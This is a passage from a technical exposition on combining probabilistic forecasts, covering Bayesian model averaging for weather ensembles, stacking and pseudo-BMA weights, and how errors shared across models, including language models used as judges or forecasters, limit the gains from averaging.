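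σ² = t² − s²(1 − 2/K).

With five members, t = 3 degrees and s = 1 degree, σ² is 8.4, nearly all of the total predictive variance of 9.2. These values imply an average ensemble range of about 2.3 degrees and an error of about 3 degrees for the ensemble mean, close to the values for the Washington temperatures.

σ has a single value for the whole training period, so the forecast does not widen on a day when the members agree but are all badly wrong. A later section describes corrections that shift the forecast's centre.

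If the members' own errors are large compared with the shared error, the formula would require a negative σ². The fitted curves can only add width, so the forecast comes out too wide. In *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, a comment on an early version of the method that had no regression step, Stephen Jewson objected that the same σ sets the average level of uncertainty, determines how strongly the uncertainty varies with the ensemble's spread, and smooths the distribution. An ensemble can require a large σ for one purpose and a small one for another. He recommended always comparing the method with plain linear regression.

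### The Pacific Northwest test

Raftery and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour forecasts from the five-member Washington ensemble for January to June 2000. Each forecast used weights, bias corrections and σ estimated from the preceding 25 days of available data, pooled over all stations in the region, so the fit never used the outcomes it was tested on. They excluded the first 63 days from the evaluation.

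| Quantity and interval | Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | Average width | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: raw ensemble range | 28.7% | 2.5 degrees | – | – |
| Temperature: BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 degrees | 90.0% | 9.6 degrees |
| Temperature: past observations only | 66.7% | 17.2 degrees | 90.0% | 28.3 degrees |
| Pressure: raw ensemble range | 53.9% | 3.9 mb | – | – |
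| Pressure: BMA | 65.4% | 4.9 mb | 90.4% | 8.3 mb |
| Pressure: past observations only | 66.7% | 13.2 mb | 90.0% | 21.8 mb |

The calibration is excellent for both variables, but the exact match for temperature slightly overstates it, because the 25-day window was chosen partly for giving 90.0% coverage on these same forecasts.

As a point forecast of temperature, the BMA weighted average had a root-mean-square error of 2.94 degrees, against 3.01 for the best bias-corrected member, 3.15 for the best raw member and 3.18 for the ensemble mean. Bias correction therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the best raw member, and weighting for the rest. For pressure, the errors were 2.59 mb for BMA, 2.66 for the best bias-corrected member and 2.73 for the ensemble mean.

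The 90% BMA intervals for temperature averaged 9.6 degrees wide, which matches the size of the errors. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.94 degrees has a 90% interval 9.7 degrees wide.

One member consistently received a weight below about 4%. Without it, the 90% intervals had the same width and still covered 90.0% of the outcomes, and the root-mean-square error was 2.93. The university dropped that member from the ensemble in August 2000. Its errors were fairly average, and its low weight has to do with its correlation with the other members, which a later section explains.

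They also simulated ensembles with known faults. When the members' variance was a quarter of what it should have been, the ensemble range contained only 22.8% of outcomes, much like the range of the real ensemble, and the 90% BMA intervals contained 90.4%. When the members' variance was four times too large, the range contained 91.3% of outcomes instead of the expected 66.7%. The 66.7% BMA intervals contained 72.0%, because the regression pulled the members together but not quite enough.

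### How long a training period

A short training window adapts quickly when the season changes or a forecasting centre updates its model, but a long one gives steadier estimates. Raftery and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 60 days. Errors and scores improved substantially up to 25 days and little after that, while the prediction intervals kept getting wider.

The right length for the training window depends on how many cases each day supplies. Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007), in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, fitted the method separately at each of 21 Canadian stations, so 25 days meant at most 25 cases. They found that too short and recommended about 40 days, though scores varied little between 35 and 50 days. With much longer windows, the regression lagged behind the season, and forecasts nine days ahead were too cold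 in spring and too warm in autumn. Subtracting each member's average error, without fitting a slope, avoided most of this bias.

### Overfitted weights

In the Canadian study of a 16-member ensemble, up to 75% of the roughly 120,000 fitted weights were small, while a few hundred were close to one. Only one of the 40 training cases changed from one day to the next, yet the weights often changed sharply. The members with the highest weights also differed between forecasts whose lead times were one day apart. Averaged over the whole year and all stations, the 16 members had roughly equal weights. Wilson and colleagues suspected overfitting and tested this by stopping the EM algorithm earlier. This spread the weights more evenly and improved the CRPS slightly, by about 0.05 degrees, but most weights stayed near zero. They thought the likelier cause was that the members' forecasts were so similar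 that a few of them contained most of the information.

Hamill (2007), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*, tested the overfitting explanation on data where the right answer was known. He took 14 interchangeable members of a single model, so every weight should have been 1/14, and forecast the temperature about 1.5 km up near Montreal four days ahead, for 8,355 days. He measured skill on a scale where 0 matches a forecast based on climate records and 1 is perfect:

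| Training data | Equal weights | Weights fitted by EM |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 40 days | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 22 years, same season | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With 40 days of training data, running the EM algorithm longer improved the fit to those data but worsened it for new data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The algorithm was estimating 15 parameters from 40 correlated cases. With 22 years of data, the fitted weights stayed nearly equal, as they should. Hamill left out the final CRPS adjustment of σ because it hardly changed the skill.

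Weights fitted over a short window are very uncertain. For two members whose corrected forecasts typically differ by d, with d well below σ, the standard error of a fitted weight is roughly σ/(d√n) for n independent cases. With σ = 3 degrees, d = 1 degree and n = 40, that is 0.47. Since a weight must lie between 0 and 1, 40 cases barely restrict it. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 3,600 cases. Shared error makes the problem worse because it raises σ without raising d.

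Hamill proposed weights based only on the size of each member's past errors. If s_k is the root-mean-square error of member k after bias correction, its weight is

w_k = (1/s_k²) / (1/s_1² + … + 1/s_K²).

The season-long errors of the five Washington members ranged from 3.01 to 3.25 degrees, so the formula gives each member a weight between 19% and 22%. The formula ignores correlations between members, but Hamill argues that this does little damage when members are nearly identical, because it then hardly matters how the weight is split between them.

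The simplest remedy for members that are interchangeable by design is to require equal weights. The E step stays the same, and the M step gives every member of a group the group's average weight. Fraley and colleagues extended the method in this way and adapted it to ensembles in which some members' forecasts are missing. For an ensemble with 50 members from one centre and 20 from another, equal weights within each group leave one free weight to estimate instead of 69.

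### Extreme weather and the pull towards climate

In *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather and a paradigm shift*, Bishop and Shanley (2008) used idealised experiments to show that methods centring a probability curve on each ensemble member tend to give unreliable probabilities for weather that is extreme for the local climate. They attributed this to the assumption that adding random noise to a forecast gives the distribution of the truth, even when the forecasts vary as much as real weather does.

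Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C around the seasonal normal, forecasts have the same standard deviation, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. When the forecast is 15 °C above normal, outcomes have a mean of only 12 °C above normal and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The mean is lower than the forecast because part of any extreme forecast is error. The chance of a temperature more than 15 °C above normal is therefore 16%, but a bell curve centred on the forecast would put it at 50%.

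In this example, the regression step of Raftery and colleagues corrects the fault by moving the centre from 15 to 12. With several members it can overcorrect. In *Inaccuracies with Multimodel Postprocessing Methods Involving Weighted, Regression-Corrected Forecasts*, Hodyss, Satterfield and colleagues (2016) worked out the case of two equally good, unbiased forecasts with independent errors of variance r, where the climate has variance P. Regressing each forecast separately gives the climate average a weight of r/(P + r), but the best combination gives it only r/(2P + r), because two forecasts together contain more information than either one. With P = 1 and r = 0.5, the weights are 33% and 20%, and the error variances of the combined forecasts are 0.222 and 0.200. Leaving out the regression is worse, at 0.250. They found the same excessive pull towards climate in five-day forecasts of wave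 heights in the North Pacific.

The size of this fault depends on how much error the members share. If two members have identical errors, the second forecast adds nothing, and separate regressions give exactly the right answer. Hodyss and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the distribution of the forecasts given the outcome, including the correlation between forecasts, and then applying Bayes' theorem with the climate distribution as the prior. Hamill limited the problem by regressing only the ensemble mean and leaving each member's deviation from it unchanged.

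### Precipitation, wind and successive hours

A normal curve suits temperature and pressure but not rainfall, which is often exactly zero and otherwise has a long upper tail. Sloughter and Raftery (2007) replaced each member's normal curve with a probability of no rain and, for the amount when it rains, a gamma distribution, which is skewed and covers only positive values. *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery, 2010) extended the method to wind speed, which is also skewed and which observers record in coarse steps. Both versions keep the mixture and the idea behind the E step, but the M step no longer has a simple formula for the spread.

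The usual procedure fits the weights separately for each lead time, so in an hourly forecast the weights for 2 p.m. are fitted independently of those for 3 p.m. *Bayesian Model Averaging with Temporal Correlation for Time Series Forecasts* describes a three-member temperature ensemble whose weights swung widely within a few hours, although the weather changes gradually. Its method also uses the indicators of which member was best at neighbouring lead times to calculate the weights and variances. This steadied the weights and improved both the point forecasts and the probabilities.

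### Software and recent use

The free R package ensembleBMA carries out the procedure. Its manual on R-universe describes a function that returns the probability of a value below any chosen threshold, such as a temperature below freezing.

Several later versions change how the method sets the spread. *A Robust Post-processing Algorithm Based on Bayesian Model Averaging*, tested on temperature forecasts from three global ensembles in 2013, adds a second variance adjustment because BMA can make a forecast too wide when the original ensemble was wide enough. *Using Non-Homogeneous Gaussian Regression to incorporate heteroscedasticity when post-processing air temperature forecasts* (Oghbaei and Arsenault, 2025) lets σ vary from case to case, which addresses part of Jewson's objection that the method uses a single number for too many purposes.

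Some forecasts described as BMA use weights that are not fitted to past forecasts. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, forecast the daily number of faults in districts of two British distribution networks up to four days ahead. They feed 51 ECMWF weather forecasts, one high-resolution run and 50 ensemble members, through a statistical model of faults and combine the results using what they call BMA. The weights follow a fixed schedule, so they cannot overfit. At the start, the high-resolution run has 50 times the weight of each ensemble member, or half the total, and its advantage shrinks steadily until all 51 weights are equal at 72 hours. The combination scored better than either the high-resolution run or the ensemble alone, especially in the first two days. Engineers at SP Energy Networks, who began a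 trial in October 2024, found the forecasts accurate enough to use in preparing for storms.

Maia and colleagues also average the forecasts' quantiles, whereas Raftery and colleagues average their densities. For two normal forecasts centred on 10 and 14 with a standard deviation of 2, averaging the densities gives a standard deviation of 2.83, while averaging the quantiles gives a normal forecast centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 2. The between-forecast variance disappears, so disagreement between the weather forecasts moves the centre of the fault forecast but widens it much less than averaging densities would.

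## Weights chosen for predictive score

The mixture weights of Raftery and colleagues do not require any model to be true, but their procedure suits forecasts produced outside it, such as those of a weather model. If regressions were weighted using the same past data they were fitted to, the most flexible one would look best. Stacking avoids this by scoring each model only on cases left out of its fit, then choosing the weights that give the combined distribution the best held-out score.

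### The optimisation problem

David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to predictive distributions. Let y_−i be the past data without case i. The leave-one-out density of model k is

g_ki = p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) = ∫ p(y_i | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | y_−i, M_k) dθ_k,

the density that the model gives to outcome i after learning from all the other cases. Stacking maximises the average log score

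(1/n) Σ_i ln[w_1 g_1i + … + w_K g_Ki],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The final forecast applies these weights to the models fitted to all the data. Another proper scoring rule can replace the log score.

Suppose models A and B give these densities to three held-out outcomes:

| Held-out case | Model A | Model B | Stacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
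| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average log score | −1.86 | −1.71 | −1.61 |

The best weights are 43% for A and 57% for B, and the combination scores better than either model alone. A scores better than B in two of the three cases but gets the smaller weight because its miss in case 2 lowers its score so much.

The EM algorithm maximises this same objective in the weather method, but here the densities are fixed. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and the starting values do not matter. If the candidates have no parameters to estimate, stacking weights and mixture weights are identical. For the truth N(0, 1) and the candidates N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1), stacking therefore also settles at weights of about 56% and 44%.

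Vague priors do little harm to weights chosen for predictive score. In the biased weather service example, widening the prior for the bias from 1 to 100 °C cut the BMA weight of M_2 from 69% to 3.6%. But if we leave out a day on which the gap was exactly the average, 1.0 °C, M_2 gives that day nearly the same density with either prior (0.1934 with the narrow one and 0.1931 with the wide one), because the other 15 days have already determined the bias.

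### Leave-one-out densities from a single fit

Computing the densities exactly means fitting every model n times. Yao and colleagues fit each model once, to all the data, and draw S parameter values θ^1, …, θ^S from its posterior distribution. Values that suit case i are too common among these draws, because case i helped to produce them. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each draw by 1/p(y_i | θ^s), which gives

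g_ki ≈ S / Σ_s [1 / p(y_i | θ^s, M_k)].

The estimate can be unstable because a single draw can dominate it. If the outcome's densities under four draws are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.21, the formula gives 0.20. Adding a fifth draw with a density of 0.01 lowers the estimate to 0.04.

Pareto smoothing reduces the problem by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for long tails, to the largest importance weights and replacing them with the values the curve predicts. A higher value of the fitted shape parameter k̂ means a longer tail and a less reliable estimate. For each case where k̂ exceeds 0.7, Yao and colleagues refit the model without that case. Bakka and colleagues, in a comment published with the paper, recommend a more cautious rule because k̂ is uncertain, especially when the tail is long.

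### Time series and prediction pools

Leaving out one day from the middle of a series still lets the model learn from the days that followed, which no forecaster can do. For time series, the leave-future-out density replaces the leave-one-out density:

g_kt = p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), M_k).

The sum of scores can start after a training period so that the priors matter less. For a longer horizon, a forecaster scores forecasts m steps ahead instead, because a model that predicts tomorrow well may predict next month poorly. Importance sampling works here too, with the model refitted whenever k̂ becomes too large.

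Economists reached the same objective while studying how to combine published forecasts. Hall and Mitchell combined density forecasts in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano described "optimal prediction pools" in 2011. A pool's weights are chosen to maximise the log score of the weighted sum of forecast densities. If forecasters issued those densities before the outcomes were known, no data need to be held out, and the weights are mixture weights estimated without also fitting a spread.

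Classical BMA uses the same one-step-ahead densities but multiplies each model's densities together before comparing models. When one model has a posterior probability near 1 but a stacking weight well below 1, Marco Ferreira, another commentator, suggests plotting the one-step densities over time, which can show why. The model may forecast better 95% of the time and fail badly on outliers, or the better forecaster may alternate between two models as the process switches between regimes.

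Philip Dawid objected that cross-validation has little theoretical foundation unless the data are independent and identically distributed, and he recommended assessing forecasts in sequence. Yao and colleagues agreed that sequential densities suit forecasting, but noted that a good average score in the past implies a good score at the next step only if the process is stable. Giving recent cases more weight in the total score partly addresses this problem.

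### Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+

Pseudo-BMA keeps the form of classical BMA but replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of the leave-one-out densities:

w_k ∝ g_k1 × g_k2 × … × g_kn.

This makes the weights less sensitive to priors, but they are still based on comparing individual models rather than combinations of models. In the three-case example, model A gets a weight of 38%. If each case occurred ten times, that weight would fall to 0.9%, while A's stacking weight would stay at 43%.

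Pseudo-BMA+ also accounts for the uncertainty of a score estimated from only n cases. It uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random weights for the past cases, recomputes the model weights and averages the results. With the 30 cases above, A would get about 24%. The weights still concentrate on one model as n grows, because the expected difference in total score grows with n and its uncertainty only with √n. Yao and colleagues recommend pseudo-BMA+ as a substitute for stacking that needs less computation, and as a starting point for the stacking optimisation.

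### The simulation with eight candidates

Yao and colleagues drew data from N(3.4, 1) and used eight candidate models, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). As the sample grew from 3 to 200, the BMA weight concentrated on N(3, 1), the nearest candidate, while stacking continued to combine models. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the better log score on new data except at extremely small sample sizes, and its predictive mean was more accurate for moderate and large samples.

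N(3, 1) loses 0.4²/2 = 0.08 per observation relative to the truth. A mixture with 60% on N(3, 1) and 40% on N(4, 1) has the right mean and a variance of 1.24, and loses only about 0.01. The extra variance comes from mixing, and more data do not remove it.

They also tried the older version of stacking, which minimises the squared error of the mean. Many sets of weights then fit equally well. A mixture with 66% weight on N(1, 1) and 34% on N(8, 1) also has a mean of 3.4, but it has two peaks and little probability near the truth. This is a reason to choose the weights by scoring the whole distribution.

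### The regression simulations

The regression experiments had 15 predictors, all with some effect, which together explained 80% of the variance of the outcome. The sample size ranged from 5 to 200, and each setting had 100 repetitions with 200 new observations for testing.

In the M-open case, each of the 15 candidates used a single predictor, so none was the true model. Stacking had the best log score even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat pseudo-BMA, which performed about as well as BMA. BMA always beat picking one model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample size grew.

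In the M-closed case, candidate k used the first k predictors, so the largest candidate was the true model. With large samples, nearly all the methods put their full weight on it, but BMA and selection by marginal likelihood did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. To test whether correcting for the priors would be enough, Christopher Franck ran intrinsic BMA, which trains the prior on part of the data, on similar regressions. It did no better than ordinary BMA. Stacking's advantage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from its robustness to priors.

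Stacking was unstable when data were very scarce. The leave-one-out score then has a large variance, and the importance-sampling approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. For the largest regression here, that threshold is roughly 80 observations.

A further experiment compared stacking with a full mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. The true model used three predictors, and each of the three candidate models used one. With up to 50 observations, the mixture model took about 30 times as long as stacking and gave worse forecasts. Stacking is less flexible because it fits the models first and the weights second, but small samples contain too little information to make use of the mixture model's extra flexibility.

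### Weights that vary with conditions

A single set of weights ignores the possibility that one model is better in winter and another in summer. Separate stacking for each season would fix this but overfit when a season has few cases. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, combine the two approaches. For condition j they write the weights as

w_jk = exp(α_jk) / [exp(α_j1) + … + exp(α_jK)],

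with α_jK fixed at zero, and give every other α_jk a normal prior with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. If σ_k is near zero, every condition gets the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If σ_k is very large, each condition has its own weights. The method estimates σ_k along with everything else, so conditions with few cases borrow from the rest. It averages over draws from the posterior, because the single most probable solution always has σ_k = 0. In an application to US election polls, the weights vary by state.

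Their theory gives stacking weights a meaning close to that of mixture weights. When nearly every case has a clear best model, each model's stacking weight is approximately the share of cases in which it is the best. The approximation is poor in the three-case example, where A is the best two-thirds of the time but has a weight of only 43% because its lead in case 3 is small. Yao adds that the model with the largest stacking weight need not be the best single model, since it can predict best in most cases and very badly in the others.

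### The Bayesian justification and the objections

A Bayesian would choose the combination of models with the highest expected score under the predictive distribution for the next outcome. Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, proved that for any given weights the average leave-one-out score approaches this expected score as the number of observations grows. Stacking, which picks the weights with the best leave-one-out score, therefore approximates the Bayesian choice without specifying the true model. The proof covers log score, squared error and absolute error, but it assumes that observations are independent and that a true model exists. If no true model exists even in principle, the expected score is undefined.

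Several objections in the published discussion concern the log score. Grünwald and de Heide simulated 50 observations whose true regression curve was flat at zero. Each observation had a 50% chance of lying exactly at the origin and was otherwise ordinary noise. With 30 polynomial models to combine, BMA produced a wildly wrong curve, and stacking had the same fault to a lesser degree. A Bayesian method that raises the likelihood to a power below one stayed close to the true curve. Stacking caught up with it at about 80 observations and BMA at about 120. Their explanation is that a blend of bad parameter values can have a good log score and a poor mean. They had to discard many unstable runs, which may have biased the comparison. Yao and colleagues replied that users interested in another quantity should stack with a score that measures it. This is a fair answer for a user with one known purpose,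 but many forecasts serve several purposes.

Winkler and colleagues objected to averaging densities at all. Averaging the quantiles of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives exactly N(3.4, 1), the true distribution in this example. This works because both candidates have the right spread and their means lie on either side of the true mean. Winkler and colleagues added that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is typically too wide. Yao and colleagues agreed that other ways of combining forecasts could do better and were interested in stacking by a score for intervals.

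Bakka and colleagues compared spatial models of fish larvae and found five that the data could not distinguish, with a small share of the observations determining the ranking. They considered any stacking weights for these models highly arbitrary. The reply addresses their doubts about importance sampling but not this serious point. Stacking has the same objective as mixture weights, so its weights are just as uncertain when there are few cases and the models are similar. The weights are then a poor guide to which model is better.

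### Real data and dependent data

*Bayesian model weighting* (Höge, Guthke and Nowak, 2020) applies BMA, pseudo-BMA and stacking to a single groundwater modelling task and concludes that only stacking is designed to improve predictions by combining models. BMA and pseudo-BMA are meant to find a single best model and average only to guard against choosing one too early, so they don't guarantee better predictions.

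Yao and colleagues used stacking to combine eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh switched from an arsenic-contaminated well to a safe one. Most of the weight went to a flexible model with separate curves for distance and arsenic level. The simplest model received 9%, even though the flexible model contains it as a special case. For very short distances, the flexible model predicted that the probability of switching falls as the safe well gets farther away. They attribute this to such curves fluctuating at the edge of the data. The trend was flatter in the combination. They inferred that the combination was good from the size of the sample and did not test it on new households.

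Recent work applies stacking to data that are dependent in space and time. *Bayesian Inference for Spatially-Temporally Misaligned Data Using Predictive Stacking* (2025) treats data recorded on mismatched areas or periods. It fixes parameters that are hard to estimate, such as the smoothness of a spatial surface, at several commonly used values, fits a model for each and stacks the results using leave-one-out densities. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) instead uses one-step-ahead densities, which the standard algorithm for its models produces without extra computation, and computes separate weights for every location and time. In both papers the candidates are versions of one model with different settings, so stacking can average over the settings, but any fault in the shared structure remains in every candidate.

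### What a mixture cannot do

A stacked forecast's probability for any event lies between the lowest and highest of the models' probabilities. If the models' probabilities of frost range from 5% to 15%, no weights can produce 30%. The stacked forecast's mean likewise lies between the lowest and highest of the models' means. At Packwood, the warmest of the five raw forecasts was 291.7 kelvins and the observation was 292.6, so any weighted average of the five is at least 0.9 kelvins too cold.

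Merlise Clyde illustrated how the candidate models limit stacking by changing the true distribution in the eight-candidate simulation to N(42, 1). BMA then puts all its weight on N(8, 1), and stacking can do no better, so both forecasts are centered 34 units too low. Yao and colleagues agreed that stacking can never beat the best mixture of the candidate models. Clyde noted that a bias correction like the one in the weather method could shift the candidates before they are combined. A later section covers such corrections.

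Weights that depend on conditions have the same limit. Yao, Pirš and colleagues give an example in which an event has probability x, one model always forecasts 50% and the other forecasts √x. When x is 10%, the forecasts are 50% and 32%. The best possible weighting relies entirely on the second model, and the result is still 22 percentage points too high.

Relaxing the requirement that weights be nonnegative and add up to one helps with some errors. Le and Clarke describe two regressions, each with one of two unrelated predictors. Weights that add up to one give each regression half the total, which halves both effects. Weights of one each recover the full relationship, because each regression omits the other's predictor. This works only for point forecasts, because densities combined with weights that add up to two do not form a probability distribution, and negative weights can produce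 negative probabilities.

Stacking also leaves the width of each model's distribution unchanged. The weather method fits σ to past errors, which include the shared error, and a regression does something similar when it estimates its own noise. A published forecast, however, may be too narrow. If five forecasters each state a standard deviation of 1 degree and their means differ by about 1 degree, but they share an error of typically 3 degrees, any mixture of their forecasts is off-centre and far too narrow.

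## What a shared error does and how to detect it

The combined forecast contains the full shared error whether a forecaster sets the weights by Bayes' theorem, by likelihood or by held-out score. A short calculation shows how much this reduces accuracy and why a forecaster who looks only at how much the models disagree will underestimate the reduction.

### The error of a weighted average

The weighted average has the error b + w_1 e_1 + … + w_K e_K. Suppose all these errors are zero on average and unrelated to one another. The variance of a sum of unrelated terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a term by w multiplies its variance by w². The variance of the combined error is therefore

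t² + w_1² s_1² + … + w_K² s_K²,

where s_k² is the variance of model k's own error. The weights affect only the part after t². Negative weights don't help either, as long as all the weights add up to one.

If five models have a shared error variance of t² = 2 and an individual error variance of s² = 1, each model alone has an error variance of 3. Averaging them with equal weights reduces the individual part to 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2 but leaves the shared part at 2, so the average has an error variance of 2.2. With 50 models it is 2.02. The typical error, the square root of the variance, falls from 1.73 for one model to 1.48 for five, and only to 1.42 for fifty.

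Better weights reduce the error variance very little here. If the five models had own variances of 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the best weights would be proportional to 1/s_k², which gives about 36% to the most precise model and 9% to the least precise. A forecaster who knew every own variance exactly would reduce the combined error variance by less than 2%, from 2.22 with equal weights to 2.18.

The formula assumes that every model has the shared error in full. If some models have more of it than others, unequal weights can remove part of it. A later section covers this using factor models of forecast errors.

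### What the models' disagreement suggests

When the forecast is due, the forecaster has the K forecasts but not the outcome. Since b cancels from the difference between any two forecasts, the sample variance of the K forecasts (dividing by K − 1) averages 1 in this example, whether t² is 0, 2 or 200.

To estimate the average's error from that spread, the forecaster has to assume something about where the truth lies. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) describes two assumptions that climate researchers make. The first is that each model equals the truth plus an independent random error, like repeated measurements of the same length, so the error variance of the average is s²/K, or 0.2 for five models. The second is that each model's simulation is a possible path for the real climate, so the truth is one more draw from the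 same population and the variance is s² + s²/K, or 1.2.

The repeated-measurement assumption sets t² to zero, and the one-more-draw assumption sets t² equal to s². Both are too optimistic when t² = 2. The table shows the consequences for a forecaster who knows s² and uses a normal distribution to build a 90% interval around the average.

| Models | Actual error variance | Assuming independent errors | Assuming the truth is one more draw | Coverage of the 90% interval, independent errors | Coverage, one more draw |
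|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 38% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 13% | 76% |
| 500 | 2.002 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 4% | 76% |

If the models are assumed to be independent, adding more of them makes the forecast steadily worse calibrated, because the interval keeps shrinking while the error hardly changes. Knutti and colleagues list several Bayesian climate projection methods that assume independence. They argue that adding models should not increase confidence without limit if the models rest on the same knowledge or, as is common, share parts of their code.

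### The effective number of models

The errors of two models have a covariance of t², because b is all they have in common, and each has a variance of t² + s². Their correlation is therefore

r = t² / (t² + s²),

which is 2/3 in the example. An average of N independent models of the same quality would have an error variance of (t² + s²)/N. Setting this equal to the actual variance, t² + s²/K, and solving for N gives the effective number of models:

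K / (1 + (K − 1) r).

Five models with r = 2/3 are as accurate as 1.36 independent ones, and fifty are as accurate as 1.49. However many models the forecaster adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r = 1.5. Clemen and Winkler worked out this limit in 1985 for sources of information that depend on one another. Survey samplers had used the same formula since Kish's work of 1965, because people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

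The formula also works when the correlation differs between pairs of models, with r as the average over all pairs, provided the models are about equally accurate and have equal weights. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine language models that graded the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. A different method based on the whole correlation matrix gave 2.16.

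The effective number measures how much the forecaster gains by averaging, so a low value does not show that the models are bad. In a perfect ensemble, where the outcome behaves like one more member, t² equals s² and r is exactly one half, so the ensemble never counts as more than two independent models.

### Agreement without accuracy

Five forecasts that agree to within half a degree are as compatible with a shared error of 5 degrees as with none.

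*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily buy and sell calls on 24 large US stocks from three language models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, queried separately. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose to buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after the market fell. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. The data cover one market over nine months, but they show that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence that a call is right.

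Debate among models can make their agreement more misleading. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. They split each error, as here, into a part common to all of a model's answers to a question and a part particular to one answer. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but changed the common part by less than 1%. An observer who took the spread of the answers as the margin of error would have concluded that debate had made the teams far more accurate.

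In weather forecasting, disagreement among models gives a little information about the size of the error, since an unsettled atmosphere tends to increase both. But in the Washington ensemble this link was too weak to reveal a shared error on a particular day. The only way to measure b is to compare past forecasts with what happened.

### The correlation matrix of past errors

The most direct check is to collect every model's errors over n past occasions and compute the correlation for each pair of models, which gives ten correlations for five models. The average covariance over the pairs estimates t², and the average variance of the models' errors minus the average covariance estimates s². In the example, these estimates would be near 2 and 1. With n independent occasions, each correlation has a standard error of roughly (1 − r²)/√n, which for r = 2/3 is 0.11 after 25 occasions and 0.06 after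 100.

The full matrix of error correlations can show groups of similar models that are not visible in the average. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, correlated the errors of models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups. The average correlation was about 0.60 overall, but the average within clusters was 0.82 when they sorted the models into three clusters and 0.91 with four. Correlations between clusters were much weaker and sometimes negative, so the hub contained a few groups of models with very similar errors.

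Their matrix also shows a problem that can arise when models join and leave an ensemble. The IHME model's errors correlated positively with those of USACE and negatively with those of the CU models, although the USACE and CU errors were strongly correlated with each other. The pairs had forecast together during different months, so their correlations come from different stages of the epidemic.

A larger problem is that correlations cannot detect a constant bias, because the calculation first subtracts each model's average error. If five models are all 3 degrees too cold on average, with independent scatter around that, the correlation between their errors is zero.

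The matrix is also less reliable if the recorded outcomes are wrong or if the forecasts used information about the outcomes. As Knutti and colleagues point out, an error in the observations appears in every model's error and looks like a shared model error. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) put questions from a prediction market to 15 language models. Eleven of them had training data recent enough to cover some of the outcomes, and their accuracy on those questions was 5 to 26 percentage points higher than on the rest. Correlations computed from such questions partly measure recall of the outcomes.

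### The average error across all members

Averaging the K errors on each past occasion gives a series that consists mostly of b. In the five-model example, b contributes a variance of 2 to the series and the models' own errors contribute only 0.2. The mean of the series estimates the constant bias, which the correlation matrix leaves out. The variance of the series minus s²/K gives another estimate of t².

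After 25 independent occasions, the estimate of the constant bias has a standard error of √(2.2/25) = 0.30, which would be nearly the same with 500 models as with five. The estimate is even less precise when the forecast periods overlap. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, plot the forecasts of euro-area growth that the European Central Bank collected from professional forecasters between 1999 and 2019. The forecasters tended to overstate or understate growth together, which Lee and Seregina attribute to the forecasters' use of the same public information. There are 81 quarterly rounds, but each forecast covers a whole year, so the series contains only about 20 separate years.

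Averaging errors over all occasions can also hide biases that cancel. If every model is 2 degrees too warm in winter and 2 degrees too cold in summer, the average error over a year is zero. Computing the average separately by season, region or type of question reveals these biases but leaves fewer cases in each group. Fortuna and Bertalanič found such a pattern in all 15 of their models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

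Past bias may also be a poor guide to future bias. Climate modellers have often evaluated their models against the same observations they used to develop and tune them, so a model's errors in simulating the present climate can be smaller than its errors in predicting the future climate. Across the models that Knutti and colleagues examined, a model's error in present-day temperature had almost no correlation with the warming it predicted.

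### Spread compared with error

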